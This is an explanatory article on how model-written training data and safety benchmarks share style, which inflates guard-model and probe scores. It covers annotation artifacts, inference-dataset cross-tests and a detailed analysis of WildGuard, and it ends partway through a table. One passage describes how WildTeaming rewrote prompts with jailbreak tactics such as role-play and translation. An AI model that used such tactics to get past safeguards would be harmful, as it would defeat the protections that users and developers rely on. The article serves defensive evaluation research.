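# When synthetic training data inflates safety benchmark scores through stylistic matching

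## How model-written text enters safety training and safety tests

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce harmful text or help a user carry out a harmful plan. Developers therefore build safety systems that recognize or refuse dangerous requests, and they measure those systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with known correct answers. Building a safety system takes thousands of examples, often far more, and language models now write many of these examples and many of the test items. This text is called synthetic data, and the model that writes it, together with its prompts and filters, is called the generator. When the same or similar generators write both the training text and the test, the two tend to share wording, length, format or tone. This overlap, called stylistic matching, can raise a benchmark score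 even if the system is no better at recognizing harm.

### Guard models, probes and safety fine-tuning

A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts, responses or the actions of an AI agent as safe or unsafe. It runs alongside the chat model, and the surrounding application decides whether to block a flagged request, log it or pass it to a human reviewer. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a guard model that checks each request before the chat model answers.

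A probe does a similar job using a chat model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. It is a small classifier that developers train on those activations. Probes are attractive because they add very little cost. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that the chat model computes its activations anyway, whereas running a second language model of similar ability could double the cost. Google has deployed such probes in Gemini. The paper also reports that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

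Safety fine-tuning changes the chat model itself by training it further on example conversations that show when to refuse and when to help with a request that only sounds dangerous. Kramár and colleagues judge that current methods of this kind are too weak to stop misuse alone, so monitors are needed too.

Real examples of harm are scarce. In the training data of *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), only 3.6% of the prompt-and-response pairs were harmful, and the researchers had to resample the data to raise the share to 20%. An obvious solution is to generate the missing examples. For the guard model in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), developers had 74 open models write pairs of risky and harmless examples. *BARRED* (2026) trains guard models on synthetic data alone and identifies diversity and faithfulness as the two basic difficulties.

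*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested whether replacing human-written text with model rewrites matters. Language models rewrote 200 harmful 4chan posts, and the experimenters kept the 184 rewrites that an automatic moderation tool still flagged. They found no significant difference between originals and rewrites in their tests. This is reassuring for a study of how chat models respond to harmful material, but it is little evidence of what a classifier would learn from thousands of such rewrites.

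### From a list of risks to a dataset

*HaloGuard 1.0* documents its pipeline in unusual detail. The developers began with a "constitution" of 46 policies, which they divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. For arson, the constitution lists words that appear in both harmful and legitimate requests, such as "accelerant", and the innocent uses most similar to harmful ones, such as fire investigation.

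Next, the generator receives a prompt that combines a subcategory with an existing prompt whose length and tone it should imitate. In one call, it writes a harmful request and a harmless counterpart on the same topic. Later steps wrap some requests in role-play or code formatting and translate others, bringing the total to 46 languages.

Filters then remove empty or garbled records. They also remove the generator's occasional refusals, which would otherwise enter the data as if a user had typed them. A judge model compares each record with the policy and rewrites any that no longer fit it. Labels mostly come from the original request, so a text requested as harmful is labeled harmful, and a consistency check looks for mismatches.

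The resulting dataset had 1,259,451 records, which the developers split into 1,227,290 for training, 21,710 for evaluation and 10,451 for testing. They kept all records derived from the same concept in one split, so that a harmful prompt could not appear in training while its harmless counterpart appeared in the test. This guards against leakage but doesn't remove the stylistic similarity between the splits, because the same process produced all three.

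The headline result, an average F1 of 90.9 for the smaller model, comes from seven outside benchmarks that are not fully separate from the training data. The generator imitated prompts taken partly from the training portions of Aegis, Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and WildGuard (a guard model project whose training and test prompts come from a common process), and tests from all four are among the seven. The developers kept the test portions out of their corpus, but an average over seven benchmarks cannot show whether the imitated style raised the scores.

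The methods used to generate safety training data can also produce benchmarks. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates new safety tests on demand. A language model proposes subtopics, the pipeline retrieves documented incidents from a public database of AI failures, and the model writes adversarial prompts based on them. Each prompt must pass a scope check, a check of its label against the source, and a quality rating by a judge model. Only the last stage, which selects items that separate strong models from weak ones, is specific to building tests. A developer could use the output of the earlier stages as training data without changing anything else.

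### When a trace becomes a shortcut

A generator picks each word according to learned probabilities, so when a pipeline sends it nearly the same instruction thousands of times, the most likely phrasings recur. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, generated prompts tend to be grammatically uniform and overly explicit, and they run longer than requested.

Wu and Wei (2026) counted such traces while making the data for *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. Claude sessions working from a shared brief wrote about 520,000 pairs, each with a harmful request and a harmless twin. A running tally listed words that appeared more often on one side so that later pairs could use them on the other. Even so, "never" appeared only in the harmful request in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless twin, and "own" had an imbalance of 14,815 pairs in the other direction. A later editing pass cut the two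 imbalances to 7,377 and 5,988.

Researchers first found this problem in text written by people. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers had written the second sentence of each pair to fit a requested answer, and they fell into habits, such as adding "nobody" or "never" to make a contradiction. Some of these habits may have come from the example in their instructions. The researchers called these patterns annotation artifacts. On one dataset, a simple classifier that never received the first sentence was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common answer. When the researchers kept only the items this classifier got wrong, the accuracy of the best of three systems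 that received both sentences fell from 86.5% to 72.7%.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the wider phenomenon in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons, but every training image shows stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, so the network learns to classify by position. It scores well on test images from the same source, and only an out-of-distribution test, one from a different source or process, reveals the error. In their medical example, a system for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital to make its predictions.

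A trace becomes a shortcut only when it predicts the label. If four in five unsafe prompts open with a polite formula and four in five safe prompts do too, the formula is harmless because it does not help a classifier tell them apart. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a trace that did predict the label. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, and the classifier then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. Translating the safe prompts too fixed the problem. Gururangan and colleagues had similarly proposed balancing artifacts across labels instead of trying to delete them.

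A shortcut raises a benchmark score only if the test contains the same correlation as the training data. A guard model that has learned to associate "never" with harm will score higher on a test whose writer also tended to use "never" in harmful examples, but the association is useless or misleading on other text. The explanation is slightly different for fine-tuned chat models, because many of their tests have only one right kind of behavior, such as refusing. The recognizable style of the whole test can then cue that behavior, even without stylistic differences between test items.

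Wu and Wei trained a classifier on 14 public safety datasets using only words and two-word phrases, without their order in the text. Its AUC, a score explained below, ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. Some of that performance is legitimate, since a request for a bomb recipe will usually mention a bomb. The result shows that surface cues were available in these datasets, but not that any particular guard model relies on them.

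### Scores, target text and inflation

Two measures recur in this field. AUC (some papers write AUROC) is the chance that a classifier scores a random unsafe item above a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. F1 requires a threshold above which the classifier calls an item unsafe. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags:

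F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is low if either one is low, so a classifier that misses most harmful content scores poorly even if everything it flags is harmful.

When harm is rare, a classifier can have a high AUC but a much lower F1. In a test of 1,000 items, for example, 37 might be unsafe, close to the 3.7% share that *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* reports. A classifier that catches 33 of them and wrongly flags 48 safe items has 89% recall and a 5% false positive rate, which is compatible with a high AUC. But its precision is 41% and its F1 is 56%. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on the share of unsafe items, so comparing F1 across tests with different shares can be misleading.

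Inflation is the gain on a benchmark minus the gain on the target text, meaning the text that the system is meant to handle:

inflation = (benchmark score after − before) − (target score after − before)

Suppose a developer adds synthetic training data to a guard model:

- On the benchmark, F1 rises from 70 to 90, a gain of 20 points.
- On real user prompts, F1 rises from 70 to 76, a gain of 6, so inflation is 14 points.

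The synthetic data did help in this example, by 6 points. Inflation is a matter of degree, and measuring it does not show what caused it. Attributing it to style requires an experiment that tests each combination of training style and test style. A system that already scores 97 also has little room to gain on either text, which distorts the comparison.

Most safety systems are meant to handle text that people write, so it is natural to test them on a human-written set, meaning one whose inputs people wrote. A human-labeled set is a weaker substitute, because people may have labeled inputs that a model wrote. In BeaverTails, a widely used moderation dataset, human annotators labeled responses written by a language model. A dataset can also combine labels from different sources. Wu and Wei found that, of the 255,992 rows they drew from Aegis 2.0, people had labeled 109,896, a jury of language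 models had labeled 80,008, and the remaining 66,088 contained synthetic refusals.

### Contamination, tuning toward a test, and easy tests

Contamination means that test items appear in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchleaking" and reports that Baidu's model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, after answering one problem from the coding test HumanEval, wrote out others that were not in its input. In total, it reproduced 96% of the test with the reference solutions. Counting every leaked item as wrong lowered the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6. Stylistic matching can occur without leaked items, so a search for copied text can miss it.

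Soft contamination, in which training items pose the same problem as a test item in different words, is nearly the reverse of stylistic matching. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that training on such duplicates of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. Training on items that were merely similar barely helped. Resemblance alone could still affect safety scores, because the most similar items available for MuSR were not very similar, and a safety label can depend on tone, while the answer to a reasoning puzzle seldom does.

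Developers can also tune toward a benchmark without touching its items, by imitating its format or writing similar examples. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing". The term refers to a developer's aim, whereas stylistic matching is a similarity between two bodies of text that can arise by accident. The two sometimes occur together. The developers of *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, noticed that prompts in the test set Gadzi Język were commands ("write how...") while most of their training data consisted of statements. They had a GPT-5 model generate prompts in the commanding style and added 1,294 of these to a training pool of 26,248. Part of the resulting gain is inflation unless Polish users with bad intentions also tend to write commands.

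Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use "contamination" more broadly and classify it by which remedies fail to prevent it. Training data may include the test item, the documents behind it, the later event that settled its answer, or the general pattern of such items. A model may also find the answer during the test itself. Keeping a test private prevents only the first of these. The general pattern, which they call distributional contamination, is closest to stylistic matching, although their example is a familiar template for word problems rather than a generator's habits of phrasing. They hold that the score shows no sign of inflation from this type. That is true of a score taken alone, which is the reason for also measuring the gain on target text. The categories are hard to apply. Two outside coders who used them to check what 29 documents disclosed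 reached a median agreement of 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Safety scores can also be high because the test is easy. Deniz and colleagues report that average accuracy on widely used safety tests has reached 97.5% in one evaluation suite and at least 99% in another. An easy test gives nearly every model a high score, whatever its training data, whereas stylistic matching favors models whose training text resembles the test. Easy tests also hide real differences between models. On fresh prompts, the safety score of Google's Gemma 3 models fell from 93.8% for the smallest to 85.5% for the largest, a gap of 8.3 points, compared with 1.1 points on the older tests.

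## Inference datasets written by language models

In a safety dataset, it is hard to separate shortcuts from words that legitimately signal harm. This is easier in natural language inference, the task in which Gururangan and colleagues found annotation artifacts. A classifier that receives only one of the two sentences in each item should have almost no basis for its answer, so a high score means that the writer left cues. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had language models rewrite a dataset that crowd workers had already written, so the cues left by each can be compared directly.

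### One premise, three hypotheses

Each item in an inference dataset has a premise, a hypothesis and a label for the relation between them. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so it is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so it is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

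The label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. "There are animals outdoors" is true of the dogs in the field and false of a photo of a cat asleep in a kitchen. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise, so the three labels are about equally common and guessing is right a third of the time. A classifier that never receives the premise should not do much better, although it can do slightly better even without a bias in the data, because a vague sentence is true of more scenes than a specific one. Researchers call such a classifier a hypothesis-only baseline, or a partial-input baseline in other tasks. As *HypoNLI* (2020) explains, a proper decision relies on both sentences, so success with only one points to a bias in the data.

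### The same instructions for people and models

Proebsting and Poliak gave three chat models from 2023 the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received, slightly changed to get output in a fixed format. The writer has to produce three new captions for a photo they cannot see: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The example with the dogs comes from these instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (the 70-billion-parameter chat version) and Mistral 7B each wrote 133,629 pairs for training and 6,525 for evaluation.

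The researchers read 300 pairs from each dataset to check the labels. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, 89.7% of Llama's and 83.7% of Mistral's, compared with 92.7% of SNLI's. They dropped a fourth model, Google's PaLM 2, after agreeing with 77% of its labels. They also checked for copying, since the models might have seen SNLI during training. The overlap in wording between a model's hypothesis and the SNLI hypothesis for the same premise and label was only about 0.2, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of words.

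They then trained two kinds of hypothesis-only classifier, Naive Bayes and BERT, on each dataset. Naive Bayes combines how often each word occurs with each label. BERT is a small pretrained language model that researchers often fine-tune for classification. BERT was right 72% of the time on SNLI, and 86% (Mistral), 91% (Llama) and 96% (GPT-4) of the time on the model-written datasets.

These three figures are slightly higher than the shares of labels the researchers agreed with after reading both sentences. With samples of 300, differences this small may be due to chance. Still, BERT identified the label the instructions had requested from the hypothesis alone about as often as the researchers confirmed that label from the whole pair. This matters for safety data because pipelines such as *HaloGuard 1.0* also take most of their labels from the request.

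### Give-away words

Proebsting and Poliak looked for give-away words, which they defined as words where at least 80% of the hypotheses containing them have the same label. In GPT-4's training set, "swimming" occurred 16,281 times, and 92% of the hypotheses with it were contradictions. Swimming rules out most other activities, and GPT-4 used it repeatedly to contradict premises. For example, for a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, it wrote that two women were swimming in a pool. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Mistral often put people on a bench instead. In its set, 98% of the hypotheses containing "may" were neutral, as were 98% of those containing "could".

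SNLI's give-away words are just as reliable as those in the model-written datasets, but much rarer. "Nobody" signaled a contradiction 93% of the time, but it occurred only 592 times. Because give-away words are more common in the model-written datasets, a short list of them is enough to predict many of the labels. Naive Bayes restricted to the ten most informative words in each training set was right more than 60% of the time on every model-written dataset, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

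Some of these words probably came from the instructions. "There" and "outdoors", both in the example of a true caption, became give-aways for entailment. "Catch" became a give-away for neutral with Llama, and "couch" became one for contradiction with Mistral. Other words reflect the same strategies that crowd workers had used. Gururangan and colleagues had noticed that workers often made a hypothesis neutral by adding a purpose, as in selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family", and GPT-4's two most frequent give-aways for neutral were "to" and "for".

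SNLI's workers had a list of frequently asked questions that told them not to reuse the same sentence. The models could not have followed that advice, because they received one premise at a time with no record of their earlier answers.

### Training on one writer and testing on another

The most useful part of the experiment for safety benchmarks is a cross-test, in which every classifier faces every evaluation set. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, an earlier version of the study, gave the exact accuracies. These are the results for BERT, in percent:

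| Writer of the training text | Tested on SNLI (people) | Tested on Llama | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

Classifiers trained on one model's text averaged 73.5% on the text of the other two models and 58% on text that people wrote. For naive Bayes, the averages were 68% and 48%.

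A developer who knows about stylistic matching might try to avoid it by using different generators, such as Llama for the training data and GPT-4 for the test. The classifier then scores 81% on the test but only 58% on human text. Relative to guessing (33%), it gains 48 points on the test and 25 on human text, so inflation is 23 points. Inflation varies with the pair of models. It is 26 points when Mistral writes the training data and Llama writes the test, but only 3 when GPT-4 writes the training data and Mistral writes the test.

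A small vocabulary of shared cues may account for much of the transfer. "Outdoors" was a cue for entailment in all three model-written datasets, and "friends" was a cue for the neutral label in both the GPT-4 and Mistral datasets. Classifiers restricted to fifty words also did better than guessing on other models' text.

But the first row of the table points to a second explanation. BERT trained on SNLI was right 72% of the time on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's text. Proebsting and Poliak found this surprising and suggested that GPT-4's hypotheses contain artifacts similar to the crowd workers'. If GPT-4 produces these artifacts more consistently than the workers did, its text will be easy to classify for a model trained on almost any dataset.

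Comparing scores within each column helps separate the two explanations, because the test stays the same and only the training text changes. On Llama's and Mistral's text, classifiers trained on another model's text did better than the one trained on human text, but by only 3 to 7 points. On GPT-4's text, they did worse by 7 to 16 points. Across the six comparisons, the average advantage of training on another model's text is roughly zero. When the training and test text come from different models, most of the inflation therefore seems to come from model-written tests being easier to solve from cues, and less from a style that models share and people lack.

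The score is misleading for the developer in the example in either case, and the remedy depends on which case applies. Writing the test with yet another generator would reduce a stylistic match, but it would do little if the new test also had strong cues of its own.

Using the same generator for the training and test sets has a much clearer effect. On each model's text, the classifier trained on that model's text scored highest. It beat the best classifier trained on other data by 8 points on GPT-4's text, 14 on Llama's and 16 on Mistral's. Models have individual habits that could produce this advantage. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that classifiers can recognize which model wrote a response, and can do so about as well after another model has paraphrased or translated it.

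### Shared habits or a shared prompt

All three generators received the same prompt and examples, so some of the resemblance between their outputs may have come from the prompt. Two safety developers would normally each write their own prompts.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and found that the most similar responses often came from several different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request resemble each other anyway. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still passed the original study's threshold for similarity. The original study's pairs of answers to the same request passed it two to three times as often. A shared prompt explains a good part of the resemblance but probably not all of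 it, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) compares wrong answer options that several models and human writers produced for the same existing exam questions. The models' options were similar to one another but generally unlike the human-written ones. The questions alone cannot explain this difference, since both groups worked on the same ones, but the instructions the models shared might.

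### Filtered text and newer generators

Proebsting and Poliak deliberately studied unfiltered output, whereas most developers edit or filter theirs. For *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini-Pro to build an inference dataset with four labels, splitting entailment into explicit and implied, and revised their prompting method each time they noticed a cue to the label. In an early version, neutral hypotheses were much shorter than the others and contradictions nearly always contained a negation. Asking for all the hypotheses in one response fixed this, but words such as "inappropriate" still marked some implied entailments. In the final version, Gemini-Pro started from the implied entailment, changed only the words needed to produce the other three hypotheses, and then paraphrased most of the results.

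A hypothesis-only classifier was right 59.5% of the time on this dataset, more than twice the 25% expected from guessing. The same type of classifier reached 70.9% on the human-written SNLI and 51.6% on WANLI, which crowd workers and a language model produced together. So model-written text does not necessarily contain more cues to the label than human-written text.

Filtering can also miss cues. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether systems can detect false medical answers. A Qwen model wrote the false answers, with instructions to keep each within 10% of the true answer's length, and the pipeline favored answers that fooled at least one of three other models. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) later trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, negation and hedging. The classifier reached an AUC of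 0.821 on MedHallu, and word count alone reached 0.710 despite the length rule.

The same six features reached 0.973 on HaluEval QA, another test for false answers, where the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval QA, so it has the same problem. On SNLI, the six features reached only 0.591, so they are less sensitive than BERT.

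In both MedHallu and HaluEval QA, however, a model wrote the false answers and the true ones came from elsewhere. The classifier may have learned to recognize the writer, since any difference between the writers would help it separate true answers from false ones. A safety dataset with generated harmful prompts and real harmless ones would have the same flaw.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full cross-test with newer generators. The closest evidence comes from a small set of 131 factual questions for which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the true and the false answers, with instructions to ignore features such as length and negation. Namjoo and colleagues trained their six-feature classifier on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and it picked the true answer in 59.5% of Claude's pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They then removed the TruthfulQA pairs with the strongest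 cues and retrained the classifier, which picked the true answer in 67.9% of Claude's pairs. These figures are rough because there are only 131 pairs, but they suggest that a much newer model also leaves some cues when it writes both answers.

### Whether classifiers use the cues

Proebsting and Poliak acknowledge that a system given the whole item may ignore the cues. They cite earlier work which found that inference models still use the premise even when they could do well without it.

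Namjoo and colleagues tested reliance on cues more directly. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write another 131 pairs with the usual pattern reversed, so that the false answers had the negations, hedging and greater length typical of true answers in TruthfulQA. Of nine classifiers built on language models' internal representations and trained on TruthfulQA, five chose the true answer in fewer than half the pairs. The worst, built on Llama 3.2 3B, was right in only 26.7% of pairs, and training it on the cleaned version of TruthfulQA raised this to 45.0%. The reversed cues evidently lowered its accuracy, but they were probably not the only cause, since its accuracy was still below 50% after training on the cleaned version and many of the false answers were awkwardly worded.

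## WildGuard, trained and tested on prompts from the same process

In the inference experiments, scores rose most when one generator wrote both the training text and the test. WildGuard, a guard model from 2024, is a safety example of that arrangement. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, its training data and its test, and includes many of the instructions given to the generator. The model is a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, fine-tuned to judge whether a user's prompt is harmful, whether the response refuses it, and whether the response is harmful. Its dataset, WildGuardMix, consists of WildGuardTrain and WildGuardTest.

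WildGuard is no longer the strongest guard model. In a comparison in *PGuard* (November 2026), its average F1 on six prompt tests was 81.0, behind Qwen3Guard (83.4 for its streaming version) and YuFeng-XGuard (83.3). On responses, YuFeng-XGuard scored highest at 88.1, and WildGuard scored 81.6. *TRACE* (2026) found that guard models built on Alibaba's Qwen models generally detect unsafe content better than those built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. The gap isn't always large, though. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an F1 of 84.8 for WildGuard and 84.9 for its own new model. WildGuard's data and test are still widely used.

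### What the training data contain

WildGuardTrain has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with a response. About 87% of the items are synthetic. Only 1,888 prompts (2%) come from real conversations with chatbots, and OpenAI's moderation tool labeled them. Annotators wrote another 9,491 prompts (11%) for earlier datasets, and GPT-4 labeled those prompts.

The synthetic prompts are either direct requests, which the researchers call "vanilla", or adversarial ones that disguise the request. For the harmful vanilla prompts, Rao and colleagues divided harm into 13 subcategories and listed narrow topics under each, such as body shaming. They gave GPT-4 a topic and a definition, and asked it to write three requests at a time that a chat model should refuse, making them as specific and realistic as possible. Software then removed prompts that shared too many short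 sequences with others.

A separate instruction produced harmless look-alikes, prompts that sound alarming but should be answered. Its example was a question about how to smash a ball in tennis. The types of look-alike, including homonyms and questions about fictional people's private data, came from XSTest, a test of overcautious refusals. GPT-4 also wrote harmless prompts on sensitive topics. Because harmful and harmless prompts came from different instructions, a habit that only one instruction encouraged, such as adding detail, could reveal a prompt's label. *HaloGuard 1.0* reduced this risk by requesting the harmful and harmless versions of a prompt in one call.

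The adversarial prompts came from a method called WildTeaming. GPT-4 extracted jailbreak tactics (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) from real conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. The pipeline then drew two to seven tactics at random and rewrote a direct prompt to use them. One resulting prompt uses role-play to request a stereotype about people from the Middle East and asks for the answer in French.

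The researchers rewrote harmless prompts this way too, so the adversarial items are almost evenly split (20,547 harmful and 20,389 harmless), and a jailbreak tactic alone doesn't indicate that a prompt is harmful. The direct synthetic items are mostly harmful (22,575 harmful and 11,849 harmless), while the annotator-written prompts are mostly harmless (2,130 harmful and 7,361 harmless). A guard model could learn from this imbalance that a direct request in GPT-4's style is probably harmful and that one in a person's style probably isn't. That shortcut would not help on WildGuardTest, where all the prompts are synthetic, and it would make the model miss harmful prompts that people wrote. WildGuard caught 99 of the 100 harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, which researchers wrote by hand, so it cannot depend heavily on this shortcut.

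### A held-out split with human labels

WildGuardTest began as 1,725 prompt–response pairs held out from the same synthetic data. It contains no prompts from real conversations or from annotators. Three people judged each pair, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.72 for refusals and 0.50 for harmful responses. The researchers used the majority label and dropped items on which no two people agreed. The paper describes the test as having 5,299 "items", which is the total number of labels across the three tasks.

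As a last check, GPT-4 classified the whole test set, and the researchers rechecked the items where it disagreed with the human label. This may have caught errors, but they did not recheck items where GPT-4 agreed, so any label they changed at this stage moved toward GPT-4's answer.

Human labels correct cases where the generator did not produce what the instruction requested, such as when a prompt meant to be harmful turns out harmless or a rewrite loses the harmful request. In an audit of 500 training items, GPT-4's labels matched the human majority on 92% of prompts, 95% of refusals and 82% of responses. Because humans labeled the test set, reproducing GPT-4's mistakes does not raise a guard model's score.

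Correcting labels does not change the wording of the prompts, however. If some stylistic habit of the generator correlates with harmful requests, correcting a few labels weakens that correlation only slightly. A guard model that could recover GPT-4's label from style alone would still agree with people on about 92% of prompts like those in the audit. Nothing suggests that WildGuard does this, but human labels would not expose it if it did.

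### WildGuard's lead on its own test and on others

Rao and colleagues compared WildGuard with other guard models and with GPT-4 on WildGuardTest and on five public prompt tests. These are the F1 scores, with the best open rival chosen separately for each test:

| Test | Who wrote the prompts | WildGuard | Best open rival | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Real users | 70.8 | 73.0 | 68.3 |
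| SimpleSafetyTests | Researchers | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| AegisSafetyTest | Annotators | 89.4 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Not stated | 72.1 | 76.1 | 70.5 |
| HarmBench | Not stated | 98.9 | 94.0 | 100 |
| WildGuardTest, direct | Models | 91.7 | 85.6 | 93.4 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | Models | 85.5 | 74.5 | 81.6 |
| WildGuardTest, all | Models | 88.9 | 78.5 | 87.9 |

WildGuard beat the best open rival by 10.4 points on its own test. On the three tests written by people, it trailed by 2.2 and 0.5 points on two and led by 4.6 on the third, Aegis. The Aegis result is not independent either, because WildGuardTrain includes 3,099 prompts from the training half of that dataset. Chance cannot explain the much larger lead on WildGuard's own test, since *DynaGuard* (2025) ran WildGuard on its own benchmark three times and found a standard deviation of 0.43 points.

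The comparison with GPT-4 shows no such pattern. WildGuard led by 1.0 point on its own test, 2.5 points on ToxicChat and 5.0 points on AegisSafetyTest. But GPT-4 may also have had an advantage on WildGuardTest, because it wrote the direct prompts, labeled much of the training data and helped check the test labels.

The results for harmful responses also suggest that training and testing on data from the same process does not guarantee a lead. The same group of models wrote responses for both training and test, yet WildGuard scored 75.4 on WildGuardTest, behind the open rival MD-Judge at 76.8. WildGuard led 82.4 to 80.9 on the public response tests.

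The refusal results include no independent comparison. WildGuard beat the best open rival by 15.5 points on WildGuardTest and by 18.5 on the only other refusal test, XSTest-Resp, but the researchers had generated that test's responses with the same models. The paper's practical demonstration has a similar limitation. Adding WildGuard as a filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks against a chat model from 79.8% to 2.4%, but the prompts came from WildJailbreak, which also comes from WildTeaming.

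### Removing one source at a time

Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard four times, leaving out one source of data each time. The table shows how many points F1 rose or fell on the prompt tests after each removal.

| Data removed | ToxicChat | Simple-SafetyTests | Aegis-SafetyTest | OpenAI Moderation | HarmBench | WildGuardTest, direct | WildGuardTest, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
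| Synthetic adversarial | +0.3 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +3.2 | −12.2 | −1.0 | −8.4 |
| Synthetic direct | +4.5 | 0.0 | +1.2 | +1.4 | −19.6 | +1.7 | +0.2 |
| Real conversations | −10.3 | −0.5 | +0.8 | −2.3 | +1.1 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| Annotator-written | +0.7 | −3.1 | −10.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −3.2 | −0.7 |

The real conversations make up 2% of the training data. Removing them lowered the score on ToxicChat, which tests real users' prompts, by 10.3 points, but the overall WildGuardTest score fell only from 88.9 to 88.7. A developer who relied on WildGuardTest alone could have dropped this data without noticing the loss in performance on real users' prompts.

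Text written by people can match a test as closely as generated text can. The effect on ToxicChat may be partly due to such a match, because ToxicChat's prompts come from a public chatbot demo run by LMSYS, and part of the real-conversation data comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same group's collection. Similarly, removing the annotator-written prompts hurt performance on AegisSafetyTest most, and some of those prompts came from Aegis.

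Removing the synthetic adversarial prompts from the training data lowered the score on adversarial test prompts by 8.4 points, while scores on three of the four public tests other than HarmBench rose slightly. A stylistic match would produce this pattern. But removing the synthetic direct prompts raised the score on WildGuardTest's direct prompts from 91.7 to 93.4. If WildGuard's score there had depended on training on GPT-4's direct style, it should have fallen. The adversarial rewrites were still in the training data and may have carried enough of that style to keep the score up, so the result doesn't rule out a match. Each figure also appears to come from a single training run, so changes of a point or two mean little.

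Both removals sharply lowered the F1 score on HarmBench. All 239 HarmBench prompts are harmful, so F1 depends only on how many the guard model flags. Calculated from F1, the share flagged fell from about 98% to 66% without the direct synthetic prompts. Style is one possible reason, but HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, and copyright violation is one of the 13 subcategories in WildGuard's synthetic data. Without that data, the guard model may not have learned to count such requests as harmful.

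### Style, definitions or skill

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that a model may score lower on WildGuardTest simply because it defines harm differently. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how large this effect can be. Qwen3Guard sorts prompts into safe, unsafe and controversial, and a developer can count the controversial ones as either safe or unsafe. For the 8-billion-parameter version, counting them as unsafe instead of safe changed F1 from 82.8 to 68.9 on ToxicChat and from 76.0 to 91.4 on Aegis. Both changes are larger than WildGuard's lead over its best open rival on WildGuardTest, although the choice mattered less on WildGuardTest itself, where the two scores were 85.6 and 88.9.

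A cross-test like the one for inference data provides more evidence. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained the same guard design separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three. These are the F1 scores:

| Training data | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardTest | Tested on ToxicChat |
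|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
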